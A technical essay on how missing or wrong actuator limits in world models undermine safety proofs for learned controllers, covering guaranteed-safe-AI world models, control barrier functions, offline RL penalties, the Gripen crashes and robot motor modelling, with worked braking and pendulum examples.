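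Verifiers for neural networks have to make the same choice even when the policy is fixed, because they work with upper and lower bounds on the network's output. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) starts from a target and works backwards to the states that lead to it. If the target is a goal, a state counts only when every command within the bounds leads there, but if the target is an obstacle, one such command is enough to make the state suspect. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls these two sets "must-reachable" and "may-reachable", and requires an inner approximation for the first and an outer approximation for the second. It also points out that some earlier backward methods need explicit bounds on the allowed control inputs, which for a motor are its operating region.

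### What "conservatively overapproximated" should mean

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that future effects in a world model should be "conservatively overapproximated" where feasible. A reader could take this to permit a simulator without actuator limits, reasoning that a vehicle with stronger brakes can do everything the real one can and more.

The paper's formal definition doesn't support that reading. The world model returns a set of possible outcomes for each state and action, so overapproximating means making that set larger. If the command is to brake at 12.5 m/s² but the real deceleration is 5 m/s², an unlimited model returns only 12.5. Its set leaves out the real outcome, so it isn't an overapproximation. A cautious model would return every deceleration from 5 to 12.5. The verifier would have to check the 5 m/s² case, find the crash and reject the plan.

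The advice is sound for a command's possible outcomes but dangerous for deciding which commands the machine can carry out, and the main text of the paper doesn't draw this distinction. Its safeguard for model uncertainty is good, but it covers uncertainty about outcomes and takes the set of actions as given.

The paper also describes a way to allow for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose engineers compare the vehicle with its model during ordinary driving and find that they agree on 99.9 percent of steps. Constant braking for 0.8 s takes 80 steps of 10 milliseconds, and 0.999⁸⁰ is about 92 percent, but the true probability of stopping is zero. The formula is right, but it requires ε to bound the error on the steps that the plan takes. Drivers rarely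 request more than 5 m/s² of braking, while this plan commands more than that at every step.

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) calls the general problem model exploitation. An optimiser that plans in an inaccurate model tends to overestimate rewards where the model is wrong, so an error that is rare in recorded data can be common in an optimised plan.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a second defence for such errors, a monitor that watches the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and hands control to a backup. It would detect the weak brakes quickly, because after 10 milliseconds of braking the model predicts a speed of 9.875 m/s and the vehicle is still moving at 9.95 m/s. But the backup has the same brakes and needs 10 m to stop. The monitor can prevent the crash only if the mismatch appears while the vehicle is still at least that far away, for example in a brake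 test earlier in the drive.

### When a controller carries over to the real machine

Control theorists have worked out exactly when a controller designed on a simplified model will also work on the real system. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, study models that replace a continuous system with a finite number of cells, each standing for a range of real states. A controller for the finite model reads only the current cell and picks a command. They link each real state x₁ to the cells x₂ that represent it, and set two conditions for every linked pair:

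1. Every command that the model allows in the cell must be one that the real system accepts in the state: U₂(x₂) ⊆ U₁(x₁).
2. For each such command u, every cell that represents a possible next state of the real system must be among the next cells that the model predicts: Q(F₁(x₁, u)) ⊆ F₂(x₂, u).

U₁ and U₂ are the sets of allowed commands, F₁ and F₂ give the possible next states, and Q maps real states to cells. The model may allow only commands that the real system allows, and it must predict every outcome those commands can produce.

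If the real vehicle accepts only braking commands up to 5 m/s², the unlimited model breaks the first condition by allowing commands that the vehicle doesn't. If the vehicle instead accepts a command of 12.5 m/s² but brakes less, the first condition holds but the second fails, because the model predicts 9.875 m/s after 10 milliseconds and the real vehicle is at 9.95 m/s. With cells fine enough to separate the two speeds, the real outcome isn't among the predicted ones.

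Because the first condition applies to each state separately, it can handle a motor whose available torque falls with speed. The joint from the earlier sections can deliver 40 N·m at 36 rad/s and 20 N·m at 42 rad/s. If one cell covers that whole speed range, the model can allow at most 20 N·m of driving torque there, because the motor must be able to deliver the commanded torque at every speed in the cell. Smaller cells recover some of the lost torque but take more computation.

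In *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models*, Meyer, Girard and Witrant (2017) satisfy the first condition by building the model only from a finite list of commands that the real system can use. For the vehicle, the list might be braking at 0, 2.5 and 5 m/s². Leaving out 5 would make the proof too cautious, with a required distance of 20 m instead of 10, but the proof would still be correct.

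Reissig and colleagues prove that if their two conditions hold, the controlled model can do whatever the controlled real system does, so a property that holds for every behaviour of the controlled model also holds for the real system. They also prove that if every controller that works with the model carries over to the real system in this way, both conditions must hold. A particular controller may still carry over from a model that breaks the conditions, as long as it never uses the part of the model that is wrong.

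### Plans that stay inside the limit

When a plan stays within what the machine can deliver, the limited and unlimited models predict the same motion, so a proof in one also holds in the other. Below 3 m/s, for example, the KAIST Hound policy trained without clipping behaved the same in a simulator with clipping. Many slow robots never come near their limits, and for them leaving the limits out of the model may do no harm.

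It is hard to know which plans these are. The next table gives the plan that minimises squared braking for each of four distances to the wall, with the vehicle again at 10 m/s. All four plans pass in the unlimited model.

| Distance to the wall (m) | Lowest peak that stops in time (m/s²) | Peak of the least-squares plan (m/s²) | What the real vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | 16.7 | Hits at 7.75 m/s |
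| 8 | 6.25 | 8.3 | Hits at 4.5 m/s |
| 12 | 4.2 | 5.6 | Hits at 0.9 m/s |
| 15 | 3.3 | 4.4 | Stops |

The proof for 15 m is valid. At 12 m the vehicle could stop by braking steadily at 4.2 m/s², but optimizing with the penalty gives a plan that peaks at 5.6 m/s². The real brakes deliver slightly less than planned at the start, and the plan can't make up for the lost braking later. A policy that reacts to its speed might well have stopped in time. Again, the weight on the squared penalty doesn't change the plan unless it is so large that crashing scores better than stopping.

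The simplest repair is to add the limit to the specification, so that a plan has to stop the vehicle before the wall and never command more than 5 m/s². The verifier then rejects the first three plans and passes the fourth. This works even though the physics in the model is still wrong, because the limited and unlimited models agree until a plan first exceeds the limit. The predicted speeds are therefore still accurate when the verifier detects the violation. For a motor, the added clause has to compare the torque at each step with the limit at that step's joint speed. It should check the torque that the position controller requests, since the policy may output a target angle instead.

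With this clause, penalising braking above 5 m/s² helps the optimiser find plans that pass, and the verifier rejects the result if the penalty's weight is badly chosen.

The clause is stricter than it has to be. A policy that commands 6 m/s² until the vehicle stops would work from 12 m, because the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and the vehicle stops after 10 m. A verifier that clips commands in its model passes this policy, but the clause rejects it. Learned policies often command more than the actuators can deliver, so the clause could reject many that work. The clause also needs the same data as clipping.

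A specification that caps total braking effort can still pass an impossible plan, because it doesn't limit braking at each moment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that specifications include bounded reward functions as a special case, so a designer could put the effort penalty itself into the specification, as a cap on total squared braking. The designer might reasonably set the cap at 50 units, the amount used in stopping from 10 m/s at the full 5 m/s². A vehicle doing 5 m/s at 1.5 m from the wall can then stop in the model by braking at 8.3 m/s², which uses only 42 units. The plan passes, but the real vehicle, limited to 5 m/s², hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s. A budget for average violations in constrained learning has the same flaw, since it also doesn't limit each moment.

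### Penalties that measure the model's error

Some penalties do carry information about the physics. They come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded data without any new trials. A model learned from the recordings will be wrong in places they don't cover, and an optimiser may exploit those errors. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty that depends on how wrong the model might be:

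r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

Here, s is the state, a is the action and u is an upper bound on the model's error for that pair. The theory sets the weight λ to γ·c, where γ is the discount factor and c = r_max/(1 − γ) is the highest total reward a policy could collect. If u really is an upper bound everywhere, a policy's penalised score in the model can't be higher than its ordinary score in the real world, so the optimiser maximises a figure that the real system will at least match on average.

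The proof uses a gap defined at each step the policy takes in the model, which is the expected future reward from the next state the model predicts minus the expected future reward from the real next state. The policy's score in the model minus its score in reality equals γ times the sum of these gaps. The penalty is at least as large as the gap at every step, so subtracting it gives a score no higher than the true one.

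For the braking plan, a correct penalty would be very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, c is 100. The paper's measure of error reaches its maximum, 2, when the model and the vehicle each have one definite next state and the two differ. The penalty for each such step is therefore 198 points before discounting, almost the whole 200-point gap between the best and worst possible runs. No plan that brakes at 12.5 m/s² would score well. So the claim that penalties can't account for missing physics is too strong, because this penalty does account for it in the score.

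Yu and colleagues change the reward but not the learned transition rule, so a verifier that checks a plan against that rule still predicts a stop before the wall and passes the plan.

The theorem also bounds only the average score. An average of 90 out of 100 could include one run in ten that crashes and scores zero. An engineer could define the reward as −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, so that the average measures only crashes, but discounting then makes later crashes count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 percent of a full crash. A guaranteed average of at least −0.01 would therefore allow the vehicle to crash at that step in about one run in five.

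The hardest requirement to meet is that u be an upper bound for every state and action. For the brakes, a valid u is zero up to 5 m/s² and large above it, so writing it down requires knowing the limit. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a reliable bound is available, while their implementation estimates the error with heuristics. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) adds that the tighter bound behind the method depends on the policy's expected future reward in the real system, which is unknown in practice.

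The usual heuristic is to train several networks on the same data and penalise actions on which they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this disagreement measures what the model doesn't know because of limited data. A limit missing from a hand-written simulator isn't caused by limited data. Five copies of the simulator all predict a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², so the disagreement and the penalty are both zero. Learned models may do better, but if the recordings contain only gentle braking, where the vehicle achieved the commanded deceleration, all the networks could extrapolate the same linear relationship and agree on the wrong answer.

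Kidambi and colleagues address the same problem differently, with a detector that labels a state and action "known" only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be below a threshold α. Any other pair sends the system to HALT, a state that it can never leave and that gives a large negative reward. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty has an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

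The hard version is better for a verifier because HALT is part of the transition rule. If the recordings support braking only up to 5 m/s², a command of 12.5 m/s² leads to HALT. A vehicle in HALT has not stopped before the wall, so the verifier rejects the plan as long as the specification counts HALT as a failure. This is a limit in the dynamics, drawn from data instead of a datasheet. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends runs that enter unreliable regions, but without the large negative reward.

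The main theorem of *MOReL* also covers average score, and its margin can be very wide. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a perfectly known starting state, a policy's real score can fall below its score in the cautious model by up to 2·γ·α/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, this margin is 198 points, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. With α = 0.0001, the margin is about 2 points, but few recordings could support a guarantee that tight.

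This kind of caution can also make the check too strict when the data are thin. If the data contain no braking harder than 3 m/s², any harder braking leads to HALT, and the verifier will require 16.7 m to stop a vehicle that needs 10 m.

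## How a certified safe region shrinks when motor limits are added

How much a missing motor limit matters depends on how many states the model counts as safe when failure is already unavoidable. In the example of the vehicle and the wall, these states covered a distance, but for a machine that has to balance, they form a region of angles and speeds. Researchers in safe control compute such regions directly. The recoverable set contains the states from which some permitted sequence of commands still avoids failure. A certified region contains the starting states that a proof covers. It should lie inside the recoverable set, but a proof based on a model without motor limits can cover states far outside it.

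### A pendulum with a weak motor

Suppose a motor balances a 1 kg weight on top of a light rod 1 m long. The rod's angle from upright is θ, its angular speed is ω, and the motor applies a torque u of at most 3 N·m. The pendulum fails if it falls past horizontal. With both angles and speeds in radians, its motion follows

dω/dt = 9.81·sin θ + u

Gravity exerts a torque of 9.81·sin θ N·m on the rod, so a motor limited to 3 N·m can just balance it at 17.8 degrees from upright. A pendulum at rest within that angle can return to upright. Beyond it, gravity's torque exceeds the motor's and grows as the rod tips further. At 60 degrees it is 8.5 N·m, so any controller that brings the rod back from rest there needs more than that.

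In a model without motor limits, the controller u = −9.81·sin θ − 4θ − 4ω cancels gravity and adds a spring and a damper. The quantity ω²/2 + 2θ² then changes at a rate of −4ω², so it decreases whenever the rod moves, and the rod settles upright from any starting angle. At 60 degrees, however, the controller commands 12.7 N·m and the real motor supplies only 3, so the rod falls to horizontal in about 0.4 seconds.

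The next table gives the recoverable set for several torque limits. The last column comes from an energy balance in which the motor pushes back at full torque.

| Torque limit (N·m) | Largest angle recoverable from rest | Fastest outward speed recoverable from upright (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 |
| 3 | 17.8° | 0.96 |
| 6 | 37.7° | 1.95 |
| 8.5 | 60° | 2.83 |

Angle and speed have to be considered together, because a rod that is already swinging back needs less help. Near upright, sin θ is close to θ, which makes the boundary simple. Let s = θ + ω/3.13, where 3.13 is the square root of 9.81. Then

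ds/dt = 3.13·(s + u/9.81)

The motor can reduce a positive s only if s is below 3/9.81, or 0.306. Above that, s grows whatever the motor does, and the same holds on the other side. The linearised recoverable set is therefore

|θ + ω/3.13| < 0.306

At 10 degrees and at rest, s is 0.175, and the pendulum is safe. At 10 degrees and tipping outward at 0.5 rad/s, s is 0.334, and the motor can no longer catch it. At 30 degrees and swinging back toward upright at 1 rad/s, s is 0.204, and the motor can catch it. A safety rule that checks only the angle would get the last two cases wrong. The width of the safe strip is proportional to the torque limit.

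### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, marks a safe set by its sign: states with h ≥ 0 are safe and states with h < 0 are not. The function also has to satisfy a condition. In every safe state x, some permitted command u must keep h from falling too fast:

max over permitted u of dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h may fall well inside the set but not on the boundary, where h is zero, so a controller that always picks such a command never lets the state leave.

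For most machines, dh/dt is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the command and a part proportional to it. If the command affects h at all, a large enough command outweighs the first part, so a model without motor limits easily meets the condition. With a motor limit, the largest permitted command may be too weak to do this.

Suppose an engineer wants to keep the pendulum from tipping past 60 degrees (1.047 rad) on one side, and chooses h = 1.047 − θ − ω/2. With the rod at rest at 60 degrees, h is zero and changes at a rate of −(8.5 + u)/2. A torque of −8.5 N·m or stronger meets the condition, and is always available in a model without torque limits. The 3 N·m motor can only slow the fall of h to 2.75 per second, so this h is not a barrier function for it. In the linearised model, h = 0.306 − θ − ω/3.13 is a barrier function for this motor, because full torque just holds h at zero on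 the boundary.

Some definitions of a certified safe region leave out motor limits. In *Safety Critical Control for Nonlinear Systems with Complex Input Constraints*, Deng, Ogura and colleagues (2024) start from a standard definition in which the best command is chosen from all real numbers. They handle the limits separately, and note that adding them to the controller's other constraints can leave no command that satisfies every constraint.

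The gap affects operation as well as proofs. Engineers usually run a barrier function as a safety filter, which changes an ordinary controller's command as little as possible to meet the barrier condition. If no command within the motor limits meets the condition, the filter has no solution. Practical versions then relax the condition to return a command anyway, but the safety guarantee no longer holds.

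### Putting the limit into the barrier

*Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (Mesbah, Pourtakdoust and colleagues, 2024) corrects a barrier function h by predicting how much h will still drop if the machine responds as hard as it can. The idea comes from a cruise-control rule that keeps the gap to the car in front above a fixed time headway multiplied by the following car's speed.

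Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s behind another at 20 m/s, with a required headway of 1 second and brakes that deliver 5 m/s². Under the simple barrier h = z − v, where z is the gap and v is the rear car's speed, any gap above 30 m counts as safe. But at 30 m the gap shrinks by 10 m each second while braking cuts the required gap by only 5 m each second, so h falls below zero even under full braking, reaching −2.5 m after one second. The prediction-based barrier subtracts those 2.5 m and requires a gap of 32.5 m. An earlier correction subtracts the full 10 m that the cars close while matching speeds and requires 40 m. Both are safe here, but the earlier one requires 7.5 m more than necessary.

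Thomas, He and Sentis (2018), in *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits*, build the limit in from the start instead of correcting a barrier afterwards. They use a "barrier pair", which joins a barrier function to a specific controller whose commands must stay within the limit everywhere in the safe set. Their pendulum weighs 1 kg, is 1.213 m long and has a 10 N·m motor, which puts its "point of no return" at 1 radian, about 57 degrees.

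The safe region combines 50 elliptical regions, each computed around a different balance angle. In simulation, an ordinary controller tried to follow a path that went just past the point of no return. The safety controller took over before the rod got there, braked at nearly full torque and stopped it inside the safe region.

### Two studies that measure the loss

In *An Iterative Method to Learn a Linear Control Barrier Function*, Liang and Lo (2022) learned safe sets for a simplified jet engine, described by its mass flow and pressure rise, and varied only the input limit. The input was unbounded, limited to ±9, or fixed at zero. Each safe set is a polygon whose edges an optimiser adjusts until every sampled state has a permitted input that keeps the engine inside the polygon.

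Limiting inputs to ±9 made the certified safe set much smaller than it was with unbounded inputs. The lost states were probably too close to the unsafe region for the limited input to steer the engine away. If no input is allowed, a safe set can contain only states from which the engine stays safe by itself.

The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is not, because the paper plots the sets for unbounded and ±9 inputs without giving their areas and does not plot the set for zero input. The method also checks the condition only at sampled states (200 in the main example), and Liang and Lo leave a proof for the states in between to future work.

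*Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) uses a harder system, a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum. It has ten state variables, for angles and angular speeds, and four inputs limited by what the rotors can do. The safety rule requires the combined tilt of the quadcopter and pendulum to stay under 45 degrees.

Training alternates between two procedures:

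1. A critic samples states on the boundary of the current safe set and moves them along it to where saturation is worst, meaning that even the best permitted command pushes the system out fastest.
2. A learner adjusts the neural network to reduce the saturation at these counterexamples.
3. The two repeat until the critic finds few bad states.

The critic's calculation is quick because a command's effect is linear, so the best command always lies at a corner of the permitted set. The barrier formula lets the network shrink the allowed region but never enlarge it, and always keeps the balanced state inside. Training could otherwise shrink the region to almost nothing, so an extra term rewards a larger volume.

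One baseline was a hand-designed barrier with a fixed formula, and an evolutionary search tuned its parameters for the same limits. The other was model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead at every step and must end each plan in a small region already known to be safe.

| Method | Boundary states where some permitted command keeps the system inside | Simulated trials that stayed inside | Volume of the safe set (learned = 1) |
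|---|---|---|---|
| Learned barrier | 99.0% | 99.0–99.6% | 1 |
| Hand-designed barrier | 78.7% | 78.7–80.3% | 53.9 |
| Model predictive control | not measured | 99.1–99.5% | 0.08 |

The hand-designed set has 54 times the volume, but the system left it in about one trial in five. In ten dimensions, a set with 54 times the volume is only about 49 percent wider in each direction, so modestly overstating what the actuators can handle greatly increases the volume of the "safe" set.

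The ratio doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the motor limits, since the hand-designed barrier already took them into account and failed partly because its formula had the wrong shape. Some of that barrier's extra volume may also be recoverable. The learned set is smaller than the largest possible one, because the predictive controller's set extends beyond it in one cross-section. On a smaller test problem, balancing a pole on a cart, the learned set reached 95 percent of the largest possible volume.

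Liu and colleagues gave up formal guarantees to reach ten dimensions. They assume the dynamics are known exactly and end each trial just after the system first reaches the boundary. One boundary state in a hundred still saturates, so the region is not certified safe, although the test results are very good.

### Certificates for neural controllers since 2025

More recent work supplies the missing proofs, mostly with Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every motion the controller produces. The pendulum's ω²/2 + 2θ² was a simple example. If these conditions hold throughout a region the system can't leave, every motion starting there converges to the target.

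*Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) studies Sigi, a real two-wheeled balancing robot whose actuators are too weak for any controller to stabilise it from every state. The paper therefore certifies only a region around the balanced position. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) goes further in theory by using one function to prove both safety and stability under limited commands, but it leaves larger systems to future work.

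A direct measurement would certify one neural controller at several torque limits, and nobody seems to have published one. The pendulums that researchers use as benchmarks would also make the limit look nearly harmless, because their motors are strong:

- *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) uses a 0.15 kg, 0.5 m pendulum with torque clipped at 6 N·m. Holding it horizontal takes 0.74 N·m, so the motor is about eight times as strong as it needs to be.
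- *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) allows four times the horizontal holding torque.
- *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows 15 N·m for a 1 kg, 1 m pendulum, or about 1.5 times the holding torque.

All three motors can lift the rod from rest at any angle, though their limits can still matter when the rod is moving fast. By comparison, the motor in the worked example supplies only 0.31 times the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal. Success on the benchmarks shows that verifiers can handle clipped commands, but it gives little evidence of how much of the certified region remains when a motor is barely strong enough.

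Comparing certified regions across papers doesn't help much in isolating the effect of motor limits, because the size of the region also depends on the method. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026), training a pendulum controller together with its certificate gave a certified volume 78.1 times that of a classical baseline, and training only the certificate gave 67.5 times the baseline. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), which uses a pendulum with a 6 N·m torque limit, starts from a small proven region and tries to certify one ring after another around it. If the region stops growing, the cause may be the torque limit, or the verifier may be unable to certify a larger region that is safe.

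### The Gripen accidents

Two crashes of Saab's JAS 39 Gripen fighter show how actuator limits can affect a real aircraft. A prototype crashed in February 1989, and a production aircraft crashed in central Stockholm during an air display on 8 August 1993. In the second crash, the pilot ejected unhurt and about 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most fairly minor. The Swedish accident board's report on that crash, Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), attributes both crashes to deficiencies in the control system.

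The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer constantly moves the control surfaces to keep it flying. The pilot steers with the same surfaces, and they can turn only so fast. Suppose, for illustration, that a surface is limited to 50 degrees per second. It can follow a command that swings 20 degrees each way at 0.3 cycles per second, which needs at most 38 degrees per second. At one cycle per second, the same swing needs up to 126 degrees per second. The surface zigzags between plus and minus 12.5 degrees and lags the command by about 0.14 seconds, or 51 degrees of phase.

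Phase margin is the extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, and Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), of Saab, give 45 degrees as typical for such an aircraft. They explain that a saturated rate limiter drastically reduces this margin and makes a pilot-induced oscillation more likely, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft and make its swings worse. This can start suddenly, and according to *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (National Academies Press), pilots of aircraft with electronic controls have no physical connection to the actuators, so they can't directly feel when these reach their limit.

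In 1993 the pilot used full sideways stick to roll out of a slow turn, and the aircraft rolled further than he intended. His corrections and the computer's stabilising commands together saturated the control system. Within about 2.5 seconds the nose movements were too large to stop, and the aircraft stalled too low to recover.

Saab's engineers had included the rate limit in their analysis, simulating landings in increasing turbulence until the wing surfaces were moving at their top speed. When the surfaces were at that limit for more than about 2 percent of the task, on average, test pilots needed very extensive corrections to keep control. The engineers had also found that a pilot could make the aircraft stall through the controls. They judged the margin sufficient because they expected no pilot to steer that way, and they did not include a warning in the pilot's manual.

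The board considered that judgement reasonable, but thought that the known effect of rate limits should have led to a deeper analysis. Several things were missing from the evidence behind it:

- The simulations didn't reproduce the pressure of a display flight, and all three test pilots in one comparison moved the stick less in the simulator than in the air.
- The stick in the production aircraft allowed faster roll commands than the one engineers had used to validate that version of the software.
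- Few test flights resembled the flying that squadrons would do.

The Gripen model therefore included the limit. The engineers knew about it but didn't examine every command that could reach it, even though they concluded that no pilot command would cause harm. FV-nytt's *JAS-kommissionens rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994) says that five months after the second crash, a Swedish parliamentary commission reported that the government should have told parliament more clearly about the control-system problems before 1989.

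According to FlightGlobal, Saab's later software contains 11 filters for pitch, roll and yaw, which restrict the pilot's commands as the control surfaces approach their maximum speed.

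## What happens when the modelled limit is itself wrong

The best objection to a hard limit in the world model is that the limit may be wrong. A simulator that caps a joint at 40 N·m lets the optimiser use all 40. If the real joint can produce only 30 N·m when the battery is half empty, the optimiser can still rely on torque the joint can't produce, as it could with no cap, though the excess is smaller. An engineer could therefore reasonably prefer an imprecise penalty on high torque to a precise but incorrect limit.

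A small error in the limit usually does only modest damage, though. If a model sets a vehicle's maximum braking at 5 m/s² and the brakes deliver 4.5, the vehicle needs 11.1 m to stop from 10 m/s instead of 10 m. A model with no limit can allow a stop in 10 cm. The objection is stronger when the limit is written as a single number, because no real actuator has just one limit.

### Why one number can't be right

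A motor's torque limit depends on how long it has to work, so the relevant limit is the peak torque for a jump and the rated torque for a long squat. Rated torque is the level a motor can normally sustain without overheating. *BRIDGE* (2026), which describes an 88 cm open-source humanoid, lists the robot's knee motors at 55 N·m peak and 15 N·m rated. Winding heat grows with the square of the current, so 55 N·m produces at least 13 times as much heat as 15 N·m.

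The limit also falls with the battery. The joint from the earlier sections runs on 48 V. If the battery sags to 42 V, the joint loses nothing at low speed and everything at 42 rad/s:

| Joint speed (rad/s) | Available torque at 48 V (N·m) | Available torque at 42 V (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 36 | 40 | 20 |
| 42 | 20 | 0 |

Battery voltage sags further as the robot's motors draw more current. A battery with an internal resistance of 0.05 ohm loses 5 V when the motors together draw 100 A.

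Joints also share a limited power supply. At 36 rad/s and 40 N·m, the joint in the worked example draws 1,920 W, of which 480 W becomes heat. Suppose three such joints share a 4,000 W supply. Any two can run at full torque, but all three would need 5,760 W. If the robot's software cuts them equally, each gets about 30 N·m. A check of each joint separately would pass a plan that uses 40 N·m on all three.

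Gearbox losses add to the difference that back-EMF creates between the driving and braking limits. If a gearbox loses a tenth of the torque passing through it, 40 N·m from the motor becomes 36 N·m at the joint when the motor is driving. When the motor is braking, the losses help slow the joint, so the braking torque there is about 44 N·m.

On some joints the torque limit depends on the joint's angle. Two motors together move the ankle of Atlas, Boston Dynamics' full-size humanoid, through a linkage, so the available pitch and roll torques form a parallelogram that changes shape as the ankle bends. *ZEST* found that using a fixed limit for each direction significantly understated the torque the ankle could produce.

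### Simulating Spot's power limiter

Miller and colleagues' 2025 model of Spot had a fitted torque-speed limit at the knees but left out the motors' shared power limit. *ZEST*, from the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics, found that model good enough for most of Spot's movements but not for a triple backflip, and made two additions to it.

The first was the robot's own power-limiting algorithm. It adds up the mechanical power and resistive losses that the commands would produce across all the motors, then cuts the torque on selected joints to keep the total within bounds. The algorithm's details are proprietary, and the team doesn't publish them.

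The second was a formula for the torque that reaches the joint:

τ_out = η·(τ_in/(1 + k·|τ_in|) − I·α) − K_c·tanh(s·ω) − K_v·ω

- The fraction describes magnetic saturation. With k = 0.00625 per N·m, a request for 40 N·m gives 32 N·m, and a request for 80 N·m gives only about 53 N·m.
- I·α is the torque spent on speeding up the motor's own rotor.
- η is the efficiency of the transmission, with one value for driving and another for braking.
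- The last two terms are friction, one part roughly constant and the other growing with speed. The tanh function, with its smoothing factor s, lets the constant part change sign smoothly when the joint reverses.

The manufacturer's specifications gave every value except the efficiency η, so the team fitted it to joint torques recorded on the real robot during movements such as the backflip. During training, they drew η at random between the lowest and highest fitted values for each type of actuator, so the policy had to work with both efficient and inefficient transmissions.

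Spot performed the continuous backflip with the resulting policy. This is good evidence that a more accurate actuator model can matter near the limits, but the team added the power limiter, saturation and losses together and doesn't report a version with only one of them. Some of the data came from backflips, so the robot probably had to attempt the motion before the model was finished.

Simulation alone may not reveal a bad actuator model. In another experiment, the team trained policies for the Unitree G1 with two models of how the motors' inertia reaches the joints, one that included the linkages at the waist and ankles and one that ignored them. Both sets of policies learned about equally well in simulation. On the real robot, the policies trained with the linkages managed a cartwheel, a table-tennis sequence and a climb down from a box, while the others consistently failed. The error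 here was in inertia, but a wrong torque limit can also go unnoticed in simulation.

### Calibrated and cautious limits

*BRIDGE* enforces torque limits calibrated by experiment at each joint speed, in both the simulator and policy training, instead of using the manufacturer's peak, which is the easiest number to find. It doesn't explain how the limits were calibrated or how far they fell below the manufacturer's figures. It is an example of good practice, but it doesn't measure the benefit because it doesn't compare policies trained with each set of limits.

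When the simulated robot failed a movement, the team blamed a motor only if its joint hit the limit repeatedly over several training runs with different random seeds and if the movement succeeded once they artificially relaxed that limit. They used this test to choose bigger motors. An engineer could also use it to decide which limits to measure most carefully, since a limit that never affects the result can be somewhat wrong without doing harm.

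*Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* sets cautious motor limits in simulation for Olympus, a 14.5 kg four-legged robot designed for jumping on Mars. The team at the Norwegian university NTNU started from the manufacturer's figures and tightened them for each task. For turning the body in mid-air, they lowered the motors' no-load speed, because freely swinging legs meet little resistance and can move extremely fast. They also capped the torque at 12 N·m, although the stronger leg motors can reach 24.8 N·m. Above a chosen safe speed, the simulated motors could only brake. For jumping, they allowed the full torque.

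Using less than the motors' full strength is sensible for a first test on expensive hardware, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that needs that strength to clear a crater.

### Learning the actuator from data

Some actuators are hard to describe with any formula. In harmonic drives, which are compact gearboxes with a flexible toothed ring, friction changes irregularly with speed, and the output lags and depends on how the joint moved before, so the motor's current is a poor guide to its torque. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues trained a small neural network to correct a simulator for the robot arm they had mounted on a Unitree B2, a 60 kg four-legged robot. The task was to throw a ball as far as possible, and a reward that simple makes it easy for a policy to exploit errors in the simulator.

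The method doesn't need a torque sensor:

1. The team sent torque commands to the real actuators and recorded how the joints moved.
2. The simulator started from a recorded state and applied the same torques.
3. Every 5 milliseconds, the network read the last 100 milliseconds of position and velocity errors at a joint and added a corrective torque.
4. Training rewarded the network when the simulated joint stayed close to the recorded one, over runs of up to 20 seconds.

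The network learns only from the conditions in its recordings. Fey and colleagues drove the actuators with square and sine waves at 12 combinations of amplitude and frequency, which gave about 50 seconds of data per actuator. They also sent random torques to all the joints at once for about five minutes. This covers many more situations than recording an ordinary policy would, but a few minutes of data are unlikely to include a nearly flat battery or a motor that has been working hard for an hour.

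Suppose an engineer records the example joint only up to 15 N·m, where it delivers everything the controller requests, so the network learns that no correction is necessary. If a policy then commands 40 N·m at 42 rad/s, the network may add nothing, and the simulated joint delivers 40 N·m while the real one delivers 20. The network could also add an arbitrary correction, because nothing in training determined its output there. A verifier can compute guaranteed bounds on the network's output for that command, but the correction the real motor needs could still fall outside them.

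A simple precaution is to apply the torque-speed limit after the learned correction. The network then corrects for friction and lag inside the operating region, and the limit applies to commands outside it, though engineers still need a good value for the limit.

### Errors in each direction

Whether it is safer to estimate a limit too high or too low depends on what the proof is meant to show. Suppose a model assumes a vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², but it can only brake at 4 m/s². The verifier passes a plan that starts full braking 8.3 m from a wall. This proof is unsound because the model overstates the braking, and the real vehicle hits the wall at 5.8 m/s.

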